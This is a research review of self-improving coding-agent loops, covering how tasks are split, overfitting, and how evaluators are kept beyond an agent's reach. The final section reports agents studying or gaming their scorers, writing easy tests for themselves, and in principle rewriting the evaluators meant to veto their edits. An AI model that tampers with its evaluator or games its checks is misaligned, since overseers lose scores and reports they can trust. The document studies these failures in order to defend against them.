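*TransHarness* expresses the effect of the starting point in a formula. Let $p_0$ be the share of tasks that the current agent solves, $r$ the share of its failures that a change repairs, and $q$ the share of its successes that the change breaks. The overall gain is

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)r - p_0q$$

Suppose an edit repairs a fraction $r$ of an agent's failures and breaks a fraction $q$ of its successes. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks improves if $q$ is less than four times $r$, but one that solves 73% improves only if $q$ is less than about 0.37 times $r$. The same edit could therefore help a weak agent and harm a strong one. For example, an edit that repairs 20% of failures and breaks 10% of successes adds 14 points to the weaker agent's score and subtracts about 2 from the stronger agent's.

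*TransHarness* describes a method that is meant to choose changes that help on other benchmarks without disturbing what already works. The agent first attempts each of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks three times. When one attempt at a task succeeds and another fails, a language model compares them and writes an intervention. Each intervention has a trigger that detects a situation in the agent's work and guidance on what the agent should check at that point.

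Each intervention then has to pass two filters. First, the system replays the intervention's trigger on recorded attempts at other tasks, using pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. It rejects the trigger if it fires on both attempts in at least 90% of pairs, or if it fires on only the successful attempt more often than on only the failed one. A separate reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, whether the guidance depends on the original task's solution, and whether it limits corrections to those needed to meet a test or a stated requirement.

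In one intervention, the original guidance was to run the existing tests and fix any failures, which could lead the agent to repair faults unrelated to its task. After a review during drafting, the guidance became to fix only the failures caused by the agent's own change and report the rest. Of the 11 interventions for the Qwen Code harness that passed the replay filter, eight passed the final review.

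These filters do not use scores from a selection group. Replaying a trigger on old records shows when it would fire, but finding out whether the agent would do better afterwards requires running the agent.

The finished harnesses ran on two other benchmarks, DeepSWE (113 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). None of DeepSWE's repositories appears among the source tasks. Each of three models ran with a simple harness and with a more elaborate one made for that model. Scores rose by 1.1 to 7.9 points across all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

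No single gain is conclusive. For the four combinations that used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, every 95% confidence interval on the full benchmarks includes zero. Twelve gains in the same direction are much better evidence than any one of them, though they are not independent because the combinations share source and test tasks.

*TransHarness* also compares its method with three others that started from the same harness and source records. The table gives the results on DeepSWE, where the starting harness solved 73.2% of tasks.

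| Method | Attempts repaired | Attempts broken | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7% | 16.8% | −4.1 points |
| Self-Harness | 13.3% | 13.0% | +0.3 points |
| RRSI | 11.5% | 11.2% | +0.3 points |
| TransHarness | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 points |

Meta-Harness had gained 2.0 points on the source tasks during search, but its score fell on the new tasks. RRSI had rejected all its candidates, so the table shows the result for the rejected candidate with the best source score.

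The methods repaired similar numbers of attempts and differed mainly in how many they broke. But many of these repairs and breakages are probably noise. Results with TransHarness differed from those with the starting harness in 22.7% of attempts, close to the 22% that Bjarnason and colleagues found between two runs of an unchanged agent. The confidence interval for TransHarness's overall gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points.

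The number of source tasks may matter as much as the filters. Harnesses built from 25 and 50 tasks scored 3.2 and 2.4 points lower on DeepSWE than the starting harness, while those built from 75 and 100 tasks scored 1.2 and 3.2 points higher. The three smaller sets went through a slightly different selection procedure, which could account for some of the difference. The 50-task harness repaired more failures than the 100-task harness, but it broke 17.1% of attempts, compared with 9.7% for the 100-task harness.

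## What does separation cost, and can a loop do without it?

When proposal tasks are separated from selection tasks, each rollout can either score a version of the agent or give the proposer a failure to study, whereas in a shared loop it can do both. When tasks are scarce, the lost evidence can matter more than the protection against overfitting. Some loops without separation have improved agents on new tasks, including one that ran no benchmark tasks during its search.

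### What 2,000 rollouts buy

A proposer that cannot read the selection tasks has fewer failures to learn from. The loop can compensate by running more tasks per candidate, but then a fixed budget covers fewer candidates. If it selects on fewer tasks instead, it rejects more good changes for lack of evidence, as when Cai and colleagues validated on 48 tasks and approved only two of 288 candidates.

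Suppose a developer has 100 tasks and can afford 2,000 rollouts, which would cost about $11,700 at DGM's rate. A shared loop lets the proposer read all 100 tasks and scores every candidate on them. A separated loop uses 50 tasks for proposals and 50 for selection. It runs every candidate on the selection tasks but only adopted candidates on the proposal tasks, because the incumbent's records are still current after a candidate is rejected.

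The table is based on three assumptions: both loops keep any candidate with a better score, the separated loop adopts half of its candidates, and chance alone makes two versions differ on 22% of tasks. A "narrow fix" solves five of the tasks the proposer has read and doesn't affect any others.

| | Shared | Separated | Separated, two attempts per selection task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the proposer can read | 100 | 50 | 50 |
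| Rollouts to score a candidate | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Candidates tested | 19 | 25 | 14 |
| Chance of adopting a real 5-point improvement | 83% | 73% | 83% |
| Chance of adopting a narrow fix | 84% | 44% | 46% |

The shared loop cannot distinguish a narrow fix from a real improvement. Splitting the tasks cuts the chance of adopting a narrow fix to 44%, the same as for a change that does nothing, but it also makes the loop miss more real improvements. Attempting each selection task twice corrects the extra misses, but the loop then tests five fewer candidates than the shared loop. The separated loop in the middle column tests more candidates only because it scores each on half as many tasks. A shared loop that used 50 tasks could test 39 candidates.

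A narrow fix that does no harm elsewhere mostly adds clutter, so separation helps more when narrow fixes cause damage. If a narrow fix lowers the success rate on all other tasks by 3 points, the shared loop still adopts it 64% of the time, compared with 27% for the separated loop.

### What extra validation data bought two prompt optimizers

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of a separate selection group for agents whose prompts changed but whose code did not. In one condition, each optimizer had a pool of 35 to 50 tasks. GEPA used the whole pool both to write prompts and to choose among them, while SkillOpt held back 10 to 15 of the tasks for selection. In the other condition, both optimizers also received a separate validation set. The table gives accuracy on 40 or 50 test tasks, averaged over three runs.

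| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA, shared pool | GEPA, extra validation set | SkillOpt, split pool | SkillOpt, extra validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 32.5% | 39.2% | 46.7% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 25.8% | 44.2% |
| Spreadsheet editing | 39.3% | 60.7% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 48.0% |

The extra data raised SkillOpt's average by 9.2 points and GEPA's by 0.6. Taking selection tasks out of an already small pool apparently hurt SkillOpt's performance substantially. Using the same tasks twice did GEPA little harm on average, although the results for individual benchmarks moved in both directions and are noisy.

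The same study tested a method with no selection step. A coding agent received the records of the starting prompt's attempts at the pool, analysed them with code it wrote, and produced one new prompt, which nobody tested before the final evaluation. Counting across all the records revealed patterns that a few examples would not have shown, such as 123 exact duplicates among 284 calls to one lookup tool. This method averaged 43.5% on the three benchmarks, the same as SkillOpt with its extra validation set. It cost about $5, not counting the rollouts that produced the records, compared with roughly $127 for SkillOpt.

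Using more rollouts in the search does not reliably help either. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) describes a prompt optimizer that needed a larger budget on HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark. With that budget, validation and test accuracy stayed within 3.3 points of each other. On LiveBench-Math, a larger budget raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy, leaving gaps of 21.0 and 13.5 points in single runs with two models. The gap was largest where the validation set was small and candidates had nearly reached the maximum score on it.

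### Scheduling evaluation separately from editing

DGM evaluates every working child on a fixed block of tasks as soon as it exists, even if the child fails the first nine in a row. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, replaced this with a schedule that decides after each step whether to create a new agent or run an existing one on one more task. Their system, HGM, creates an agent whenever

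$$N^{0.6} \ge |T|$$

where $N$ is the number of task evaluations so far and $|T|$ is the number of agents. A budget of 800 evaluations therefore allows about 55 agents, with an average of 15 evaluations each. Agents that do well on their first few tasks receive more.

HGM also chooses parents differently. It scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all of its descendants. If the clade has passed $S$ task evaluations and failed $F$, its estimated value is $S/(S+F)$. Suppose agent A solved 3 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 40 of 60, while agent B solved 6 of 10 and its descendants 10 of 40. A's clade scores 61% and B's scores 32%, so HGM favours A, whereas DGM would favour B. The choice includes some randomness, which gives agents with few results a chance of being chosen.

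This rule exists because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the correlation between an agent's score and its best descendant's score, weighted by the number of evaluations, was 0.29 in DGM's runs. HGM's estimate had a correlation of 0.78, even after Wang and colleagues removed the branch that contained the best descendant. Pooling a family's results also reduces the influence of any one agent's luck.

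HGM separates the timing of editing and evaluation, but not the data. Like DGM, it has one pool of benchmark tasks, and its algorithm does not reserve any of them for selection. It also does not reduce the number of rollouts in the comparison below, where each method was allowed 800.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | CPU-hours, DGM | CPU-hours, HGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 1,231 | 517 |
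| Polyglot | 20.3% | 27.1% | 30.5% | 2,385 | 347 |

HGM saves reserved processor time because it can edit one agent while it evaluates others, so processors rarely sit idle. It solves only about two more tasks than DGM on each benchmark. Running tasks in parallel also slightly inflates a new agent's early results, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Many agents in these runs solved all of their first ten tasks.

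A longer run used 8,000 evaluations on all of SWE-bench Verified and raised accuracy from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in Verified, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain of 11 tasks. This suggests that most of the improvement was real, although both benchmarks draw on the same repositories. A developer could combine HGM's schedule with separated data by running HGM's evaluations only on selection tasks.

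### Choosing tasks to suit each change

If a change affects only how an agent handles refunds, running it on tasks about address changes produces mostly noise. HarnessLens, a system from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, saves rollouts by choosing different tasks to test each change. It edits the instructions, skills and tool descriptions of existing coding agents but leaves their underlying program alone. It works as follows:

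1. Run the starting harness twice on each of 30 training tasks, group the tasks by goal, and use the records to propose changes.
2. For each change, choose at least five tasks, including failures it should fix, similar tasks, and successes it might break.
3. Run the incumbent and the candidate on these tasks. One model session compares their behaviour without seeing the edit, and another then judges whether the edit caused the differences.
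4. If the edit caused an improvement and no losses, repeat the comparison on a second batch, made up mostly of tasks from the 30 that have not yet served to test a change.
5. Adopt the candidate if the evidence still supports it and its score on the second batch is higher.

The proposer has read the starting harness's attempts at all 30 tasks, so the second batch is not held out. The system also fills the batch mainly with tasks that the starting harness solved at least once. The batch is therefore better for detecting regressions than for showing that an improvement carries over to other tasks.

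Xu and colleagues tested HarnessLens on three coding agents (OpenCode, Codex and Pi) with four benchmarks covering retail service, banking questions, database queries and terminal tasks. They compared it with Self-Harness, Meta-Harness and HarnessFix, a method that repairs flaws found in failed attempts. The last three columns give the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Maximum budget | Selection group within the 30 tasks | OpenCode | Codex | Pi |
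|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | 4,800 rollouts | 10 tasks | −1.8 | +0.4 | −3.5 |
| Meta-Harness | 660 rollouts | None | −1.5 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| HarnessFix | 300 rollouts | 10 tasks | +2.7 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| HarnessLens | 200 rollouts and model sessions | None | +5.7 | +3.1 | +4.2 |

HarnessLens had the best average result and used the smallest budget. The two methods that held back ten tasks had very different results, so a selection group that small evidently doesn't guarantee success. Each figure comes from one evolution run per benchmark and one attempt at each test task, and HarnessLens's lead over HarnessFix is only 1.7 to 3.0 points.

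In single runs with OpenCode on three benchmarks, replacing the chosen tasks with a fixed or random batch of ten removed the whole gain, because no change passed verification. Choosing the tasks but accepting any change that raised the score kept half the gain on retail service and none elsewhere. Raw scores were misleading on such small batches. For example, one candidate scored 50 points higher than the incumbent, but the comparison found no task that the edit itself had fixed.

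The method helped most where many tasks shared a weakness. With OpenCode, accuracy on database queries rose from 37.5% to 45.8%, partly because several failures involved the same mistake with maximum and minimum values. Terminal tasks had less in common, and accuracy on them rose only with Codex, by 2.8 points. SWE-bench issues from many repositories may also have less in common, so these savings might not carry over.

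### A shared set of cases that worked

The best evidence for using the same tasks to propose and select changes comes from a study of a simulated robot arm. *Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that controls the arm by looking at screenshots and moving a virtual gripper. A separate proposer read the full records of the agent's attempts at a fixed set of training cases and made one change to the harness per round. The new version replaced the incumbent only if it succeeded on more of those cases. The study had no separate cases for selection, but 100 test cases came from ten tasks that the proposer never saw.

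Wei and colleagues ran the loop for 30 rounds with four sizes of training set. The starting harness succeeded on 51% of the test cases.

| Training cases | Changes adopted | Gain on training cases | Gain on test cases | Final test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +20 points | −4 points | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | +40 points | +3 points | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | +15 points | 0 points | 51% |
| 100 | 8 | +19 points | +16 points | 67% |

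With 100 cases, most of the measured gain carried over to new tasks, even though the proposer had read every case that decided its changes, but with 10 cases almost none of it carried over. With only five cases, one lucky result raises the score by 20 points, so the loop can adopt a change by chance. Few candidates can then score higher, and the five-case run rejected every candidate from round 4 onwards. A set of 100 can register an improvement of one or two points.

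The strict comparison, which adopted a change only if it raised the score, also mattered. In parallel runs that adopted every change, success on the 100 training cases rose from 42% to 47% by round 5, then fell to 34% by round 8 and ended at 38% in round 10. Success fell from 40% to 15% with 20 cases and from 40% to zero with five. With the strict comparison, the loop rejected 22 of the 30 changes in the 100-case run. A large sample did not prevent decline when the loop adopted every change, and the strict comparison did not produce a better agent when the loop had only five cases.

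The larger set's advantage may come partly from compute. The 100-case run needed at least 3,100 training rollouts, compared with 155 for the five-case run, and nobody gave the smaller sets the same budget. There was one run of each size, and the 16-point gain is a little over twice its standard error. Wei and colleagues also didn't test a separated version, such as 50 cases for proposals and 50 for selection.

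### Improving an agent without scoring it

Ren and colleagues removed task scores from the search altogether. Their method, Explore-then-Integrate (ELITE), relies on the fact that a coding agent's changes to itself are programs, which a language model can read and compare. Each generation has four steps:

1. The model reads the current agent's source code and describes seven weaknesses, each with a proposed remedy.
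2. The agent implements each remedy separately, always starting from the same parent.
3. Automatic checks discard versions that don't compile, load or stay within the permitted files.
4. The agent reads a summary of every remaining version and the full code of the most promising, then writes one new version that combines the compatible ideas. This version replaces the parent if it passes further checks, including a trial of its tool calls and main program flow.

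Starting every version from the same parent makes the changes comparable. In one generation, one version of the shell tool reported whether a command had failed but stalled on long output, while another could read long output but did not report failures. A tool combining the two returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct failure code.

The table compares ELITE with DGM and HGM, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. The accuracies for all three are averages of three runs, but the evaluation counts, times and costs for DGM and HGM come from one run each.

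| | Task evaluations in the search | Time | Cost | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | | | | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 810 | 43.2 hours | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 800 | 15.7 hours | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 hours | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

All three benchmarks are held out for ELITE, because no task result influenced its search. For DGM and HGM, only SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot are held out. They searched on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that appear in the table, so luck and fitting to those tasks could have raised their scores there. ELITE came within 3 points of them on those tasks and did better on the other two benchmarks, where the comparison is fairer.

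The test tasks may still have influenced ELITE's design. Ren and colleagues tried three, five, seven and nine remedies per generation, and seven, the default, had the highest average score on these benchmarks. If they picked seven for that reason, the reported scores are slightly inflated, but using five or nine lowered the average by no more than 1.3 points.

ELITE probably did well partly because it started from DGM's crude initial agent, which was easy to improve. In the first successful generation of one run, six of the seven separate versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, far above the starting 60.0%. Selection therefore mattered mainly for rejecting the seventh, a broken version that scored 3.3%. Without the automatic checks, ELITE's final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro and did much worse than the starting agent on the other two benchmarks.

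The checks cannot detect a version that runs properly but solves fewer tasks. In the same run, two of the five versions ELITE adopted lowered the SWE-bench Pro score, and ELITE kept them because it could not detect the drops. The final score was still 86.7%. A stronger starting agent, mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, also improved, from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by 8 and 6 points on the other benchmarks, but this was a single run.

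Another variant used task scores for selection. In each round, it ran all seven versions on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks, for a total of 210 rollouts, and kept the highest-scoring one. Its final agent scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 6 points more than ELITE, but 3 points less on SWE-bench Verified and 7 points less on Polyglot. In this single run, selecting by score helped only on the benchmark that supplied the scores.

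### Where to spend a fixed budget

For a crude harness with obvious faults, searching without task scores is probably the best use of a small budget. Most sensible edits help at this stage, and automatic checks can remove the broken ones. The 800 rollouts that ELITE saves would be enough to run the starting and final agents on 400 new tasks each, which would measure the overall gain to within about 5 points.

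With only a few dozen tasks, splitting them leaves too few for either generating candidates or selecting among them. A loop can use the same tasks for both if it tests each change on the tasks it should affect and checks that the edit caused the improvement, as HarnessLens does. This works best when many tasks fail for the same reason. The score on the shared tasks is still unreliable, so the developer needs other tasks to check whether the agent improved.

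Sharing about 100 cases is reasonable when rollouts take little compute, new tasks are hard to obtain, and the loop rejects any change that does not beat the incumbent. The robot experiment supports this choice, though only for one kind of agent. HGM's schedule suits any loop that runs many evaluations in parallel, whether or not it divides its tasks.

Separation is the better choice when there are several hundred tasks. The proposer then has more failures than it can use, so hiding some of them does little harm. Separation is also more valuable for a strong agent, because most of the remaining edits are narrow or harmful, and selecting on a shared score would accept more of them. A strong agent also needs a large selection group, because its remaining possible improvements are small.

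## How can the separation survive an agent that rewrites its own code?

Dividing the tasks into groups protects the selection score only if the agent cannot read the selection tasks or interfere with their grading. A self-improving coding agent may be able to do both, because it runs commands and edits files as part of its work. The usual protection is to keep the evaluator, the selection tasks and the acceptance rule where the agent cannot access them. This prevents tampering but not ordinary overfitting, which can occur without access to the evaluator.

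### Why a split may be only a convention

If the selection tasks sit in a folder beside the agent's code and the proposer is instructed to read only the proposal tasks, the separation lasts only as long as the proposer follows that instruction.

The problem is smaller for a prompt optimizer. It produces text, and a fixed program inserts that text into the model's instructions, runs the tasks and records the scores. A coding agent has two opportunities to reach the evaluator, first through its shell while it writes a candidate, and then through the candidate's code when that code runs during scoring.

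Scoring can also leak information by accident. If a harness keeps notes between tasks, it may record the selection tasks while attempting them, and the next proposer may read those notes. In *Hyperagents*, agents gave themselves a persistent memory without being asked. Those agents were already allowed to read earlier evaluation results, but a separated loop would have to delete such notes after every scoring run.

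A written rule may achieve little, as *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) shows. An optimizer wrote a rule file for a coding agent, and the first rule forbade finishing with an empty or untested patch. On 20 Django tasks, the agent finished without verifying its work six times, compared with three times before it had the file. When another version of the harness enforced such checks in code, the number fell to zero. The counts are small and that version had other changes too, but a rule that the agent can ignore is weak protection for a set of selection tasks.

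Putting the separation rule in the agent's own code doesn't protect it if the agent can edit that code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, for a formal model of self-rewriting programs, that some workable sequence of edits can rewrite any region of the source, including an evaluator meant to veto such edits. The proof shows only that this is possible and doesn't estimate how often it would happen. A firm safeguard therefore has to come from outside the program, such as file permissions it cannot change.

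### The protected verification layer

Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM), the protocol that limits false adoptions over a whole run, depend on such a boundary. Wu and colleagues call the part outside it the protected verification layer. It has four components, which no candidate may bypass or rewrite:

- **The evaluator** runs and grades both versions. An agent that could edit it could turn failures into passes, and the statistical test would then confirm an improvement that did not exist.
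- **Access to the confirmation data** determines who can see the tasks and when. Without this control, the proposer could write changes to fit the tasks or wait for a favourable draw.
- **The test itself** is the code that compares the results with the required threshold. An agent with write access could lower the threshold, or keep checking a test that is valid for only one look.
- **The record of the error budget** counts the tests so far and the error level that each has used.

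The last component is easy to overlook because a loop can corrupt it without tampering. SGM gives its first test an error level of 2.5% and makes later tests stricter, so the error levels of ten tests add up to about 4.5%. If the program crashes after each test and restarts its count at one, every test runs at 2.5%. The upper limit on the chance of a false adoption across ten tests then rises to 25%, although each test still looks valid.

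The loop has to save a test's error level permanently before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could stop a test that was going badly and run it again, leaving no record of the first attempt. Each candidate in a round also needs its own entry, unless the test was designed to compare them together.

The layer must also check that the version it installs is the one it tested. In their image-classifier experiment, Wu and colleagues did this by checking the adopted model's hash before training the next candidates from it. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes.

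*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a practical version of this boundary for a research agent that edits its own harness. Every proposer and scorer runs in a fresh, isolated container with no network access by default. The agent's container never contains the private tasks, scoring code or passwords. The system scores solutions elsewhere, without relying on the agent's account of what it ran, and rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. It also holds unusually large gains for human review.

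### Reading the evaluator

The evaluator should be hidden from the agent as well as protected from edits, because an agent that can't change the evaluator can still study it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their scorer worked, not by stealing answers. In a DGM run that rewarded agents for reducing measured hallucinations, Zhang and colleagues found that agents more often improved the measure without solving the problem when they could see the checking code.

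### When agents write their own tests

An agent can also make its score meaningless without intending to cheat, by writing easy tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that wrote programs to play Atari games. Each model revised its program and the tests for it over ten rounds, while a hidden evaluation measured how well the program really played.

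On Pong, six of seven models finished with −21, the worst possible score, despite scoring between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1 on their own tests. The researchers then compared several acceptance rules on Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and a human 30.5. The table averages the final scores of six models, with three runs each.

| Acceptance rule | Average Breakout score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 9.1 |
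| The model may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| The program must beat a trivial one | 6.1 |
| The program must pass the model's own tests, or the old version stays | 9.6 (five models) |
| Hidden external audit | 21.5 |
| External audit, with its scores shown to the model | 15.4 |

The hidden audit compared each candidate with the incumbent on games that the model never saw. It returned only a decision, and it rejected only candidates that were clearly worse. Rejecting changes based on the model's own tests gave almost no benefit, so the benefit came from the outside evidence. Results varied widely between runs (one model's average of 35.1 had a half-range of 26), but the hidden audit scored highest or tied for highest with all six models.

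Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any rule that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the rule rejects a harmless change and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - TV$$

where $TV$ is the largest difference that any observation could show between the two kinds of change. If even the most revealing observation is only 20 percentage points more likely after a harmless change, the two error rates add up to at least 80%. A rule that wrongly rejects 10% of harmless changes would then accept at least 70% of harmful ones. An external audit helps only if its evidence distinguishes them better.

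SWE-bench supplies tests that the agent did not write, so these results apply more directly to a coding agent that works without a benchmark and evaluates itself with unit tests it wrote.

### What DGM and *Hyperagents* keep fixed

The two best-known open-ended systems draw the boundary in different places:

| Component | DGM | *Hyperagents* |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and workflow for solving tasks | Editable | Editable |
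| Procedure for diagnosing failures and planning changes | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one experiment |
| Evaluator and task data | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of iterations | Fixed | Fixed |

*Hyperagents* lets agents edit, among other things, their memory, logging, error handling and number of model calls, within a time limit for each iteration. The stated reasons for not letting them edit the rest are safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable.

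Both systems protect the grading from edits but still let information about the selection tasks reach the proposer. In *Hyperagents*, only the final test tasks are hidden from the proposer.

Some agents in *Hyperagents* wrote code to record scores and calculate trends. This is harmless as long as the official scores come from the fixed evaluator. If the loop used the agents' own records to choose parents, a bug in that code could change which versions survived.

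### Letting agents choose the parents

One experiment in *Hyperagents* extended what agents could rewrite to include the rule for choosing parents. The search began with random selection, and in each iteration the newest agent in the archive chose the parents. The tasks were predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. Scores are averages over the two test sets, and each figure is the median of five runs.

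| Rule for choosing parents | Test score |
|---|---|
| Initial agent, before any search | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by agents | 0.491 |
| Designed by people | 0.532 |

None of the differences between the three rules is statistically significant. Within a few iterations, every run in which agents could edit the rule had replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method for balancing good options against untried ones. It adds a bonus to each agent's score:

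$$\text{bonus} = w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

Here $n$ is the agent's number of children, $N$ is the total across all agents, and $w$ is a weight. With $N = 20$ and $w = 1$, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 1.74 and one with eight children gets 0.58. Later versions added further bonuses and explored more when progress slowed. This complexity may have made them less dependable than the human-designed rule.

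The agents started with a rule that chose parents at random, so the experiment did not test whether they could improve a good rule. It also kept the evaluator fixed. A bad rule for choosing parents wastes iterations on weak agents, but it cannot give a weak agent a high score. The results therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if agents could rewrite their own evaluator.

### Full self-modification and a fixed judge

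A fixed evaluator limits what a self-improving system can become. It may favour the wrong skills or stop distinguishing between agents once they solve most of its tasks. Progress in *Hyperagents* levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and the evaluation never changed. The long-term aim of that work is to let agents modify the tasks and the evaluation too.

If an agent can change its evaluator, a higher score no longer shows that the agent has improved. Someone has to judge the new evaluator by a standard that the agent did not choose, and that standard becomes the fixed part. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Wu and colleagues accept the limit in SGM, which supports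 self-modification inside the boundary but gives no guarantee for an agent that rewrites its own verifier.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers programs that may propose any change, including changes that refer to the acceptance procedure itself. It proves that no acceptance procedure that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and accept every real improvement, even if the proposer cannot see the procedure. Limiting evaluation time and the number of proposals makes both possible, but only with respect to the limited score being measured. Coding benchmarks already have such limits, so the practical question for them is whether the score measures the right thing.

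### When people change the evaluator

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change an evaluator, such as a faulty test or a new kind of task. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument that the new evaluation is valid, because passing under the old rule does not count as passing under the new one. Their result that, with high probability, an agent never gets worse also assumes a fixed objective.

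The new evaluator needs its own check on cases that were not used to design it. *Veritas* (2026) does this for a system that writes programs to grade agents' work. It splits the tasks into three groups and keeps an edit to the system only if the edited system's verdicts agree better with the official ones on the validation tasks. It kept four edits in 32 rounds.

The developer also needs to know which past decisions a new evaluator would change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes scoring the same frozen candidates with the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference. If the new evaluator would have rejected three adopted changes, the reference can show whether those rejections would have been right.

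As with newly released tasks, the loop then has to rescore the incumbent before comparing it with a new candidate. It also has to rescore any archive because, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, outdated scores can keep unsafe older versions in use after the safety rules become stricter. Changing the evaluator does not reset SGM's error budget.

### Why isolation does not prevent overfitting

An agent can overfit without ever seeing the evaluator. No permission setting would have blocked the multiple-choice shortcut in LiveMath, for example.

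In their coding experiment, Shah and Kathrotia graded patches outside the agent's environment and removed the repository history, where an agent might find the official solution. When one edit raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18, accuracy rose on the 12 development tasks but fell on the eight validation tasks. The loop rejected the edit, which also used too many tokens. The edit may have overfit the development tasks, but with so few tasks the difference could also be luck.

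Isolation also cannot correct a weak grader. In *Infinity Machine*, two of the human-written graders were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them, even though the agent could not read or edit them.

New tasks reduce overfitting but do not protect against an altered evaluator, which would inflate the scores on those tasks too. A developer can check for tampering by rerunning the final agent on the original selection tasks with a clean copy of the evaluator. A drop much larger than the usual noise suggests that something had changed the grading. If the score stays about the same in the rerun but falls on new tasks, the more likely causes are luck, overfitting or an agent that had read the selection tasks. Records of which files the agent opened can help show whether it read those tasks, provided that the agent cannot edit the records.
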